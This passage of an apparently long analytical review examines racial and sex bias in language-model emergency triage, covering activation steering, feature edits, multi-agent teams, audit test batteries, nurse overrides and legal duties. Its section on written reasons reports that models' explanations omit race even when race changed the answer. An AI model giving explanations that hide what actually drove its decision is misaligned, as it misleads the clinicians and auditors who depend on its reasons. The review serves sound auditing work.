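The edit reduced bias where instructions had failed to. Across the four open models and all the realistic settings, the remaining gap was typically under 1 point and always under 2.5. The directions came from simple invented examples, but the edit also worked on real résumés. It reduced bias even when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group. Models had favoured applicants linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Blinding could have prevented this only by deleting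 the alumni group, which is a legitimate detail.

General ability fell by different amounts across models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma 2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma 3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma 3 12B lost 3.7. In settings with no initial bias, the average share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8%.

These are the best results for any steering method here, but hiring is an easier case than triage because an applicant's sex should never affect the decision. A triage model that treats every patient as halfway between male and female might miss a possible ectopic pregnancy, and a general-knowledge test wouldn't reveal that. Before using such an edit, a hospital would need positive controls for conditions that depend on sex, with the correct triage level agreed in advance. It would also need a model whose internal activity it can change, which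 rules out most commercial models that hospitals use over the internet.

### Switching off single features

Researchers can get finer control with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites an activation as a combination of thousands of features, few of which are active at once. Many features match a recognisable topic, so a researcher can look for one about race and turn it up or switch it off.

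Ahsan and Wallace searched two Gemma 2 models for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or White from hospital discharge summaries. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In both models, the most predictive feature responded to "African-American" and to mentions of cocaine. In the smaller model, it also responded to mentions of incarceration and gunshot wounds.

They next tested whether the feature influenced decisions. The models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Turning the feature up raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up a feature for White patients raised the share by at most 9 points. None of the reasons the models gave mentioned race. The researchers had chosen how far to turn the feature up partly by how often doing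 so produced a "Yes", so the results show that the feature can change answers when amplified, but they don't measure its effect under normal use.

Switching features off had mixed results. When the models generated a patient with a given condition, the patient was nearly always Black. Switching off the main race feature reduced the share of Black patients more than an instruction did.

| Condition in the invented case | Share Black, no change | With an instruction | With the feature off |
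|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share as better but don't say what the correct share would be. Fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black women in the US, so the correct share would depend on the population.

With real notes and pain cases, the edit did almost nothing. Switching off all the identified race features, seven in one model and nine in the other, left the racial difference unchanged in three of five tests, including both pain tests. In the other two it shrank slightly, for instance from 0.51 to about 0.46 on the logit scale for fibroids. Editing five layers instead of one didn't help, and the plain instruction did better in four of the five tests.

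They suspect that in longer clinical text, information about race is spread across many features and mixed with medical concepts. If so, removing all the information about race would remove medical information too. Karvonen and Marks's success doesn't refute this, because they used larger models, edited every layer and worked on a task with little medical content. Nobody has yet compared the two methods on the same clinical cases.

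Changing one feature can also disturb others. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, added 300 features, one at a time, to each of four models as they processed general text. Adding the same feature could shift a model's output in different directions depending on the context, and it often changed unrelated features downstream. Measurements taken before steering partly predicted which features would have fewer of these side effects. The prediction was weakest in Gemma 2 2B, the base version of the smaller model that Ahsan and Wallace edited, so a hospital couldn't rely on it to pick a safe race feature in that model.

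### Correcting only some answers

Sakib and colleagues took a different approach, developed for clinical notes. Their method has no direction for sex and doesn't need to know what is causing the errors. It looks at which answer, "Yes" or "No", the model leans toward at an early layer and at the last one, and decides for each note whether to intervene. Write the two leans as $m_e$ and $m_l$, with positive numbers meaning "Yes". The correction is

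$$e = \begin{cases} m_e & \text{if the signs match and } |m_l| - |m_e| > \tau \\ -\max(m_e, 0) & \text{if the signs match but the lean has not grown by } \tau \\ 0 & \text{if the signs differ} \end{cases}$$

and the model's final lean changes by $2\alpha e$, where $\alpha$ is again the strength. If the lean grew by more than $\tau$ between the two layers, the method reinforces it. If an early "Yes" failed to grow, the method pushes toward "No".

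Across the 16 diagnoses, the new method fixed 17.7% of Llama's wrong answers and broke 1.3% of its right ones, a net gain of 201 correct answers out of roughly 17,000. On about 70% of the notes, two existing methods of steering internal activity had net gains of 3 and 19, compared with 146 for the new method. Asking for step-by-step reasoning broke 47.5% of the right answers.

The answers also became less sensitive to the patient's stated gender. The correction reduced how often changing the gender changed the answer, from 53.5% to 38.0% of cases for high blood pressure and from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes. These are large improvements, but the model is still unusable for diagnosing high blood pressure, because its answer changes with gender in more than a third of cases.

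It is less clear that the model became fairer. Reinforcing an answer makes any small edit, including a change of gender, less likely to reverse it, so the drop in inconsistency may reflect greater stability in general. The researchers also changed the gender in the question but not in the note, so in some versions the question probably said "male" while the note said "she". That contradiction could have caused some of the original inconsistency.

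No one has tried the method on triage, where the second line of the rule could be risky. If the question were whether a patient is high-risk, the method would change some hesitant "Yes" answers to "No", and patients whose "Yes" was correct would be undertriaged. On the discharge summaries, it made only 0.1% of correct "Yes" answers wrong. But a discharge summary describes a completed hospital stay, while a triage note may contain only a complaint, a pain score and one set of vital signs.

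## Telling a reduced disparity from a hidden one

When steering improves a model's score on a fairness measure, it may have reduced the disparity, so that fewer patients get a different triage level because of who they are. It may instead have hidden the disparity from the measure the hospital watches, while the disparity still affects who gets which care. Each of the usual measures captures only part of the problem, so a better score on one of them isn't enough to show which happened.

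### What counts as a reduction

When a disparity has really been reduced, the net shift between matched versions of a case is smaller. Proxies such as insurance or housing also have less effect, except where they carry medical information. Among real patients, demographic groups differ less in how often the model undertriages people who later need critical treatment, and in how often it moves lower-risk people up to level 2. Added signs of an emergency move a case to the right level as reliably as before.

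Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because a small audit will miss most differences. In an equivalence test, which is more demanding, the auditor decides in advance how large a difference would be negligible, and concludes that any difference is negligible only if the whole uncertainty range lies inside that margin. Young and Matthews used this test in their audit of pain treatment, which covered 17 models and either stated each patient's race and sex or implied them with a name. Every difference in rated pain was within one point on a scale from 0 to 10. The evidence on opioids was weaker, because they couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in the part of the study that used only six cases.

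The same test applies to Gemini-3-Flash, whose net shift against women fell from 1.7 points to 0.6 when Young and Matthews added a fairness instruction to the triage prompt. With 9,346 pairs and a flip rate of 11.7%, the 90% range around the 0.6-point shift runs from about 0 to 1.1 points. An auditor could call the remaining overall lean negligible if they had chosen a margin of 2 points, but not if they had chosen 1 point.

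The pain audit also tested directly for one kind of masking. Developers train models to be careful about race, so a model might treat patients alike when the case states their race but not when only a name suggests it. Young and Matthews predicted that models would rate pain lower, and recommend strong opioids less often, for Black and Hispanic names than for White men's names. No model showed that pattern. Gemma 3 seemed to rate everyone else's pain higher than White men's, but this apparently came from low ratings for one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. If the audit had used only one name per group, it could have reported a bias that a second name would not have confirmed. However, the cases were short, and the audit did not test cues such as address, insurance or dialect.

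### Better figures, same disparity

Under the fairness instruction, Gemini's group averages converged while pairs still differed. Its flips became more balanced between women and men but no rarer. Women as a group were better off, so this is partly a real reduction. But nearly balanced totals can hide opposite disparities in subgroups, such as one against older women and another against younger men. Young and Matthews report breakdowns by age and complaint only for the plain instruction, so these don't settle whether this happened under the fairness instruction.

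A disparity can also reverse direction. The fairness instruction gave GPT-4.1-Nano a 4.2-point lean against men, where it had shown no clear lean before. The demographic parity difference is an absolute value, so it stays the same when a model goes from leaning 2 points against women to leaning 2 points against men.

A model can also look fair by giving nearly every patient the same triage level, as Gemini did in 93% of its answers when told to reason step by step. Its flip rate was still 11.6%. If the other 7% of answers were scattered at random, the two versions of a case would differ about 13% of the time (2 × 0.93 × 0.07), which is close to the observed rate. The flips therefore look like near-random exceptions, which would fall about equally on women and men. That would explain Gemini's even directional ratio.

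The pain audit had a milder version of this problem. On the larger set of cases, 9 of the 17 model configurations offered the White male patient an opioid in at least 95% of answers, so no other patient could be offered one much more often. Llama 3.2 3B gave every patient the same pain rating within each case, so an auditor can learn very little from the lack of a difference in its ratings.

A model that doesn't respond to a demographic label can still sustain a disparity through proxies. In Zhang's study, GPT-4o-mini treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of greater urgency, and White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same triage level. A hospital that tested only the model's response to race labels would miss the resulting advantage for White patients.

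### Teams that agree on a biased answer

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before giving one answer, hoping that the copies will correct one another's mistakes. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang and colleagues tested whether discussion also removes bias.

Each team had five copies, or agents, of the same model. The agents first answered alone, then read some of their colleagues' answers and revised their own, twice. Finally, the model took the role of the attending physician and combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tried four ways of connecting the agents:

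| Arrangement | Whose answers each agent read |
|---|---|
| Shared pool | All four colleagues |
| Ring | Its two neighbours |
| Chain | Only the agent before it |
| Hub | The central agent read everyone, and the others read only the central agent |

They ran five models in each arrangement, three times each, on Black and White versions of the same 120 Boston cases. In all 20 combinations, the team's final decision was on average more urgent for the Black version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The agents' independent answers had also been more urgent for the Black version on average. The final decisions were more urgent for the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs and tied in the other three.

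Agreement among agents can preserve a disparity. For a 47-year-old man with a fever and a history of cardiac arrest, all five Qwen3 agents at first gave the White version level 3. Three gave the Black version level 2, and two gave it level 3. After one round of discussion, the two agents that had rated both versions the same switched to level 2 for the Black version. The team was then unanimous on each version, but its ratings for the two versions differed by one level.

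Wang and colleagues call this laundering because each version's record looks reasonable by itself. Comparing accuracy by race would not have exposed the disparity either. On the 60 cases that had a nurse's triage level for comparison, the average error for the Black and White versions differed by no more than 0.044 of a level in any combination. A matched test of the final decision does expose the disparity, and a matched test of each model alone would too, since all five already showed a disparity in the same direction.

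The table shows the gap averaged over the four arrangements. Each figure is how much more urgent the Black version was, as a fraction of a level.

| Model | Agents alone | Team decision | Fairness instruction at last step | Race removed at last step | Agents told to correct themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.038 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.061 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.056 | 0.042 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
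| MedGemma 27B | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.053 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 0.076 |
| Average | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.045 | 0.044 | 0.071 |

On average, then, discussion did not change the gap. Wang and colleagues also say that every model had at least one arrangement that amplified its bias, but their figures make this doubtful. The agents give their first answers before any discussion, so the arrangement can't affect them. Yet Mistral's first-answer gap was 0.022 in the ring runs and 0.086 in the chain runs. That difference arose by chance alone, and it is larger than any change between first answers and final decision in the study.

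Nearly all the flips seem to be one level, so a gap of 0.044 of a level means a net shift of about 4.4 percentage points, as large as DeepSeek-V3.1's lean against women. The small number of patients is again a bigger weakness than the size of the gap. Llama's 14 flips in the shared pool, all toward the Black version, could come from only five patients. The study is descriptive and relies on the consistency of direction, with no uncertainty ranges for a wider population of patients. The 20 combinations share the same cases and five models, so they are far from 20 independent confirmations.

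For sex, the study reports a difference that appeared only during the discussion. In Qwen3 teams connected through a hub, the male–female gap in imaging recommendations changed in ten cases between the first answers and the first round of discussion, each time toward more imaging for the man. The researchers found no sex disparity in the final decisions. This consistency is unlikely to be chance, but the result comes from one model and one arrangement, and the researchers call it exploratory. If the final decisions really were equal, nobody's care differed, so the shift would be a warning sign and not yet a masked disparity. However, a combined score for all six of the team's decisions rose from 0.042 to 0.110, on a scale from −6 to 6, so a small difference may have remained in the final decisions.

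### Why the corrections failed

The first two corrections changed only the last step, in which the model combined the agents' answers. One instructed the model to ignore demographics, and the other removed race from the case text. Neither changed the gap by more than about 0.02 in any combination, because the agents' answers already differed between the two versions when they reached the last step. If all five agents assign level 2 to one patient and level 3 to another, a model without access to either patient's race will probably reproduce the difference.

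Removing race earlier works better on this test. When Wang and colleagues gave every agent a case without race, the gap was zero, as it had to be with identical inputs, and accuracy hardly changed. Their result is therefore evidence against blinding too late, not against blinding in general.

In the third correction, every agent read a warning that language models can rely on stereotypes, along with an instruction to make sure its decision would be the same for an identical patient of any group. The gap grew in 17 of the 20 combinations, and for Phi-4 it more than doubled. An agent that sees only one version of a patient can't check what it would have decided about the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting individual agents can't fix a disparity that comes from how the team combines their answers. That explanation seems weak, because the agents already rated the Black version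 as more urgent before combining their answers. A simpler possibility is overcorrection. The warning draws attention to racial disparities, and the extra caution could push the agents further in the same direction. Comparing their first answers with and without the warning would help test this.

### Showing a team several versions

The researchers then gave each of the five agents a different version of the patient: White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, and one with no race stated. The last step read the version with no race. In the shared pool, where every agent read all the others, the gap between the agents that saw the Black and White versions was 67% to 94% smaller by the final round than the ordinary teams' gap. In the ring, it was 33% to 100% smaller. The chain did worst, with the gap widening for three of the five models.

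The 67% to 94% figure describes how closely two agents inside the new team came to agree, not a reduction in unequal care. The ordinary teams' figure is the difference between two final decisions, one for each version. The new team, which Wang and colleagues call a diverse-perspective ensemble, makes only one decision per patient. Its agents read the same five versions whatever the patient's recorded race, so the final decision can't depend on it. This also holds for the chain, where the gap between agents often grew. When the gap between agents is measured in both kinds of team, the new team's final-round gap was still at least 58% smaller in both the shared pool and the ring.

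Agreement between the agents also doesn't make their answer right. The shared-pool ensembles gave a less urgent level than the nurse in 36% to 54% of cases, about as often as the ordinary teams did. Removing race from every agent's text was simpler, gave similar accuracy and guaranteed a gap of zero. Wang and colleagues argue that the ensemble could still help when proxies reveal a patient's race, but they did not test this. Insurance and medications, for example, would be the same in all five versions unless someone varied them too.

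A less prominent experiment comes closer to showing a real reduction. The researchers built one shared-pool team from five different models, and its gap fell from 0.044 in the first answers to 0.017 in the final decisions. It also had the lowest average error of any team in the study. Unlike the ensemble's figure, this one compares final decisions for the two versions. But the result comes from three runs of one team, and the first-answer gap varied from 0.025 to 0.067 between runs, so the fall could be partly due to chance.

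### Whether the reasons reveal the influence

Evidence from clinical tasks suggests that a model's explanation is a poor check for disparities, though it may seem the best one available to a nurse who sees only one patient and so can't run a matched test.

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3 and Mistral agents write a reason for every answer. The agent teams' final triage levels differed between the Black and White versions of a case in 62 of 720 pairs. The researchers found no mention of race in the 1,983 reasons written in the runs for those pairs, after searching for racial terms and indirect references and reading a sample of 100. Writing reasons didn't remove the disparity, which was 0.042 for Qwen3 and 0.076 for Mistral.

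Some of the 62 differences were presumably due to chance, and in those pairs an explanation that omits race is accurate. The average gaps imply that about 52 differences favoured the Black version and 10 favoured the White version. If chance produced those 10 and about 10 of the 52, then race made the difference in roughly 40 pairs, and none of the explanations for those pairs showed any sign of it.

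Ahsan and Wallace have more direct evidence, because they altered the models' internal race feature and the explanations never cited race as a reason. They had told the models to begin by stating the patient's race. In one example, the smaller model wrote "African American" and changed its answer from "No" to "Yes", but the reasons it gave were stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. However, the intervention was artificial and both models were small.

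Larger models' explanations can also omit such influences, at least outside medicine. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) tested models on questions designed to reveal social bias. On one question, GPT-4o chose a particular person 8% of the time when identity details were included and 95% of the time when they were removed. Its explanations never mentioned those details as an influence. Claude's often did, typically when it declined to answer because doing so might reinforce a stereotype. Auditors therefore can't rely on models to disclose the influence of identity, even though they sometimes do.

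The reasons that models do give may also have had little effect on their answers. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that only 19.2% of the symptoms and 31.8% of the anatomical findings that clinical models cited had driven the answer. This is a problem for triage, where the explanation will usually cite symptoms. A plausible account of the patient's chest pain is weak evidence that the chest pain determined the triage level.

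Asking the model what would have changed its answer may not help much either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) asked six models to make a small, realistic change to a medical exam question so that a different answer became correct. Only 25.3% of 900 attempts succeeded. The task was hard because the researchers picked the new answers mechanically, and there may have been no simple way to make some of them correct. Still, MedGemma 27B answered 87.1% of the original questions correctly but made a valid change in only 63.3%. A model's statement that it would have given a White patient the same level therefore deserves little weight. Rerunning the case with the other label is a much better check.

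### A test battery for a steered model

A hospital should run these tests before and after steering, on the complete system, using its own prompt and margins set in advance. Testing the underlying model elsewhere isn't enough. In the pain audit by Young and Matthews, Gemma 3 12B recommended the high opioid dose for the White male patient in 6% of answers when it ran on a local computer and 31% through an online provider. The numerical precision, software and prompt format also differed, so the cause is unclear, but a hospital that switched between the two would be using a system it hadn't audited.

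No single row is enough to tell a reduced disparity from a hidden one. A system that never receives the patient's race, or always receives every version, passes the matched test automatically, so it has to be judged by the proxy and real-patient tests.

| Test | Result that indicates reduction | Result that indicates masking |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text, several runs | The noise floor is no higher than before | The noise floor rises, and random flips make the directional ratio look balanced |
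| Matched versions, mostly near the line between levels 2 and 3 | The net shift falls within the margin, overall and for each main complaint and age group | The overall shift is near zero but subgroups lean in opposite directions, or the lean reverses |
| Spread of levels and agreement with a reference | The model still uses the full scale, and agreement holds up | Most patients get the same level, and agreement collapses |
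| Positive controls, each with a set target level | Every group's cases reach the target as often as before | Groups look equal because the model now misses emergencies in all of them |
| Proxy details, such as housing, insurance and ambulance arrival | Details without medical meaning have less effect, and relevant ones keep theirs | The race label has no effect, but proxies move levels as much as before |
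| Real patients who later needed critical treatment | The gap in undertriage shrinks, and no group has more missed emergencies | The matched gap disappears, but the gap between real groups remains |
| Real lower-risk patients | Groups get upgrades to level 2 at similar rates | Undertriage is equal, but one group still gets more upgrades |
| Final decision of a team of models | The final levels meet the same margin as a single model's | Agents agree with one another, but the final levels still differ between versions |
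| Written reasons | None, because silence about race or sex is not evidence of fairness | Levels differ between versions, and the reasons cite only clinical facts |

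## Nurses using the recommendation, and the duty to audit

A triage model's recommendation affects a patient only through the nurse, who can accept, change or ignore it. Care can therefore be unequal even when the model treats every group alike, and a biased model may do little harm if nurses disregard it. There is little evidence on how nurses respond to recommendations. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a systematic review, found too little measurement of whether clinicians accept the advice, and gaps in the evidence on equity.

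### A triage tool in use

The news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* describes Taylor and colleagues' study of a tool that shows nurses a recommendation on screen. The tool works through a "tree" of possible decisions, so it is one of the older risk-prediction tools rather than a language model. Taylor and colleagues reported that triage improved and that patients spent less time in the department. Nurses who had the tool were also more attentive to patients who needed admission, surgery or intensive care.

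Taylor also co-wrote *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025), a short paper that covers a rollout at several sites. Figures that probably come from this paper appear in *Racial Disparity Report spotlights AI triage inequities*, a marketing article from AI CERTs, a company that promotes professional certifications. According to the article, sensitivity, the share of seriously ill patients whom triage identifies as high-severity, rose by 7.7 percentage points for Black patients and 2.4 points for White patients.

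If those figures are right, their meaning depends on each group's sensitivity before the rollout. Suppose triage had identified 65% of seriously ill Black patients and 70% of seriously ill White patients. The rollout would have brought both groups to between 72% and 73%, almost closing the gap. If both groups had started at 70%, the rollout would have opened a gap of about 5 points in favour of Black patients. Sensitivity also rises whenever nurses rate more people as urgent, so interpreting the change fairly requires the matching figures for lower-risk patients.

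The model's share of the gain is also hard to determine. AI CERTs credits calibration, continuous feedback and the nurses' freedom to override, and a rollout without random assignment can't separate their effects. Three of the paper's seven authors, including the first two, list Beckman Coulter Diagnostics among their affiliations, so a replication by an unconnected team would be valuable.

Other evidence on equity is thinner still. In the studies that Ashour and El-Banna reviewed, which run to the end of 2025, the equity findings were projected from assumptions, not observed in patients. Their own modelling suggests that AI-assisted triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, but 45 to 120 more false alarms. Nurses might reasonably override any of these false alarms, so it matters whether they do so equally often for every group.

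### Instructions and flags

The wording of the advice can affect whether clinicians follow it. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical training. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion.

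One group received no AI advice. The others received advice from either an even-handed model or a biased one that recommended calling the police much more often for Black or Muslim men. The researchers created the bias by training GPT-2, a small, old language model, on just 2,000 short example sentences. For some participants, the advice was worded as an instruction, such as to call the police. Others saw only whether the model had flagged a risk of violence.

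The table gives the clinicians' odds ratios for choosing the police. The last column compares calls where the model recommended the police or flagged the call for them with calls where it did neither.

| Advice | Black vs White man | Muslim man vs religion not mentioned | Model advised police vs did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | |
| Even-handed, instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
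| Biased, instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Even-handed, flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased, flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The clinicians showed no significant bias without advice, but when they received instructions from the biased model, they chose the police significantly more often for Black men and for Muslim men. Clinical training gave no clear protection, since people without it had similar results (1.55 and 1.72). The clinicians also followed the biased instructions about as readily as the unbiased ones. This is understandable because each clinician saw only one version of each call and, like a triage nurse, had nothing to compare it with.

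The flags did not produce a significant bias, and Adam and colleagues conclude that flags left people room to use their own judgment. But the evidence for this is weaker for race, where the range around the flags' 1.12 runs from 0.76 to 1.65. That range includes the 1.54 seen with instructions, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. For religion, chance is a less likely explanation for the difference between the wordings. The clearest difference is in how far clinicians followed the biased model (2.82 against 0.87).

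Flags also have a drawback. Clinicians followed the unbiased model less when it only flagged a risk (1.57 against 2.74), so a hospital that switched to flags might lose some of the benefit of good advice. An ESI level is close to an instruction because it is the value the nurse would enter. The nearest equivalent to a flag would be a note such as "possible cardiac cause" with no level attached. The experiment didn't involve triage levels, and stating race and religion outright may have made participants wary, so the result is only a reason for a hospital to test its wording.

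### Physicians with GPT-4

Clinicians might also respond differently to the same advice depending on who the patient is. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor with chest pain in an outpatient clinic. Half saw a White man and half a Black woman, both reading the same script. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions and could change each answer after getting help from GPT-4. For the first two questions, they all read the same prewritten response, and for the last two, they could ask ChatGPT anything.

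| Average share of questions correct | White man | Black woman |
|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4's help | 47% | 63% |
| After GPT-4's help | 65% | 80% |

The first question was about triage, and only 12% of the physicians initially chose the right answer, which was a full dose of aspirin and referral to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a stress test within two or three days, and 26% chose to see the patient again in a week. Many of the later gains came from this question.

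Accuracy rose by about 18 points in both groups, so there was no sign that physicians trusted the advice more for one patient than for the other. With only 25 physicians in each group, though, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. Physicians were about 16 points more accurate for the Black woman before GPT-4's help and 15 points more accurate after it, so the advice left the existing gap almost unchanged. Goh and colleagues don't know why physicians were more accurate for her. An earlier study with the same videos had found bias in physicians' answers, and they suggest that being watched by a researcher may have changed physicians' behaviour this time. Because the patient's race and sex changed together, the trial can't show which of them mattered, or whether two effects cancelled out.

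None of these studies showed triage nurses recommendations from a current language model. A trial that did so would need to randomise both the patient and the advice, so that some nurses saw a recommendation and others saw none for the same filmed case. The filmed ESI cases with White, Black and Hispanic actors, already shown to nurses without AI, would be a good starting point.

### How uneven overrides create a disparity

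Suppose a model treats two groups of 1,000 clinically similar patients identically, and nurses then change some of its recommendations. The numbers are invented.

| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends level 2 | 300 | 300 |
| Of these, nurses lower to level 3 | 30 | 60 |
| Model recommends level 3 | 700 | 700 |
| Of these, nurses raise to level 2 | 70 | 35 |
| Final level 2 | 340 | 275 |
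| Total overrides | 100 | 95 |
| Lowered patients who later need critical treatment | 3 | 6 |

The model would pass every matched test, but the final levels differ by 6.5 percentage points. The total number of overrides doesn't reveal this difference, because it is nearly the same in both groups. The accuracy of the downgrades doesn't reveal it either, because one in ten downgraded patients is critically ill in each group, even though twice as many critically ill Black patients end up waiting. An auditor therefore has to count downgrades and upgrades separately.

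In general, if the model recommends level 2 for a share $m$ of a group, nurses lower a share $d$ of those patients, and nurses raise a share $u$ of the others, the share who end up at level 2 is

$$U = m(1-d) + (1-m)u$$

For the Black patients, this is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275. Several models have rated Black patients as more urgent by around 4 points. If this model did the same, recommending level 2 for 34% of Black patients instead of 30%, the final gap would fall from 6.5 points to 3.5. If the hospital then corrected the model but not the nurses' overrides, the gap would widen again. Letting the two disparities offset each other isn't a remedy either, because the patients the model moves up may not be the ones the nurses move down.

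It is unknown whether nurses override the recommendations in this pattern. In hospital records, nurses tended to give Black patients less urgent levels, which would fit the pattern if nurses override the advice whenever it conflicts with their own impression. The equal gains in the GPT-4 trial are weak evidence against it.

### What to record after deployment

The hospital must first store the AI's recommendation and the nurse's final triage level as separate entries, with the time and the model version. If it keeps only the final level, nobody can later tell whether a disparity came from the model or from how nurses responded to its recommendations.

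*A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety* shows what such a log can reveal, although it examined physician support for a nurse phone line and didn't test AI. Decision-support software recommended how soon each caller should get care, and a physician then agreed or changed the advice. Over 15,196 calls, physicians agreed with 56% of the recommendations, lowered the urgency of 34% and raised it for 10%. A record of only the final advice would not have shown how often physicians thought the software was too cautious.

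The same log would be nearly useless for comparing groups. Only about 180 of the patients (1.3%) were African American. If physicians had lowered the urgency for 34% of them, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points either way. A hospital needs about 200 level 2 recommendations in each group to reliably detect that nurses lower 10% of them for one group and 20% for another. If the rates are 10% and 13%, it needs about 1,800 in each group. Smaller hospitals would have to pool their records or wait years. Disparities are even harder to detect among patients who belong to several groups at once. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026) warns that looking only at age or only at ethnicity can miss patients for whom several disadvantages add up, such as older people from ethnic minorities who also face a language barrier.

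Agreement is also ambiguous, because a nurse who enters the recommended level may have followed the advice or reached the same level independently. One solution is to ask nurses on a sample of shifts to enter their own level before the recommendation appears, which is how the GPT-4 trial separated first judgments from changed ones. Another is to run the model for a period before launch without showing nurses its recommendations. ReachMD's summary of a review of AI in children's care lists this kind of parallel running alongside staged rollout, equity audits and incident reporting.

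Overrides should be compared between patients with the same recommended level, similar complaints and ages, and preferably the same nurse. Even then, a difference isn't automatically bias, because the nurse can observe things that aren't in the model's inputs. Some inputs are also less accurate for one group. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* (2026) points out that pulse oximeters overestimate oxygen saturation in people with darker skin. A Black patient whose reading is 93%, just above the ESI's limit, may actually be below it. Nurses who know this should move such patients to a more urgent level more often, and a hospital that required equal override rates would be discouraging them from doing so. A matched test can't detect this problem, because the faulty reading is the same in both versions.

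The check on overrides therefore has to include patient outcomes. The auditor can count how many patients in each demographic group later needed critical treatment, both among those whom nurses moved from level 2 to level 3 and among those whom nurses left at level 3. As in the studies of nurses, the best measure is treatment that physicians rarely give without a pressing reason.

Hospitals also need to repeat the matched tests and positive controls, because a model can change without the hospital doing anything. Goh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advice on their chest-pain case stayed stable through August 2023. By May 2024, the same prompts sometimes led ChatGPT to recommend a stress test within two or three days, where it had previously recommended the emergency department. Rerunning a fixed set of cases on a schedule, and after any change of model, provider or prompt, would catch a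 shift like this. Hospitals should also check overrides whenever the wording of the on-screen advice changes, since wording alone altered how far clinicians followed a model.

If a hospital retrains its model on the final levels in the example above, the model may learn the nurses' disparity. Nurses would then override fewer recommendations, which could look like an improvement.

### Legal duties

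The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists emergency patient triage systems among its high-risk uses. It requires hospitals using these systems to monitor their operation, keep the logs under the hospital's control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee them. Those people must be able to override the system, and the Act specifically mentions the danger of relying too readily on its output. These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, possibly until December 2027, so hospitals need to confirm the date in force.

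The closest US equivalent is 45 CFR 92.210, a 2024 federal rule on "patient care decision support tools". As adopted, it prohibits health care providers that receive federal funds from discriminating through such tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use inputs that measure those characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Federal officials rewrote the regulations under the statute behind this rule in 2020 and again in 2024, so a hospital should check the current text and how the government is enforcing it.

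The duty to look for risky tools depends on the tools' inputs. A blinded triage model, which takes in no stated race or sex, might therefore fall outside that duty even if it responds to insurance or ambulance arrival. The general prohibition would still cover it. This issue is becoming more common because a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026).

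The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software as a device, but a 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In 2022 the FDA said that software for time-critical decisions didn't qualify, which would have excluded much triage software. AI CERTs says that new guidance from January 2026 lets some triage tools skip review before sale if clinicians make the final decision. AI CERTs doesn't cite a document for this, so a hospital should read the FDA's guidance directly.

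The condition about independent review is a weak safeguard against disparities. A nurse can check whether the stated reasons suit the patient, but in the tests described earlier, race almost never appeared in the models' stated reasons, even when it had changed the answer. If a tool qualifies for the exemption, the FDA won't have reviewed it before sale, and the hospital's audit may be the only one for differences between groups.
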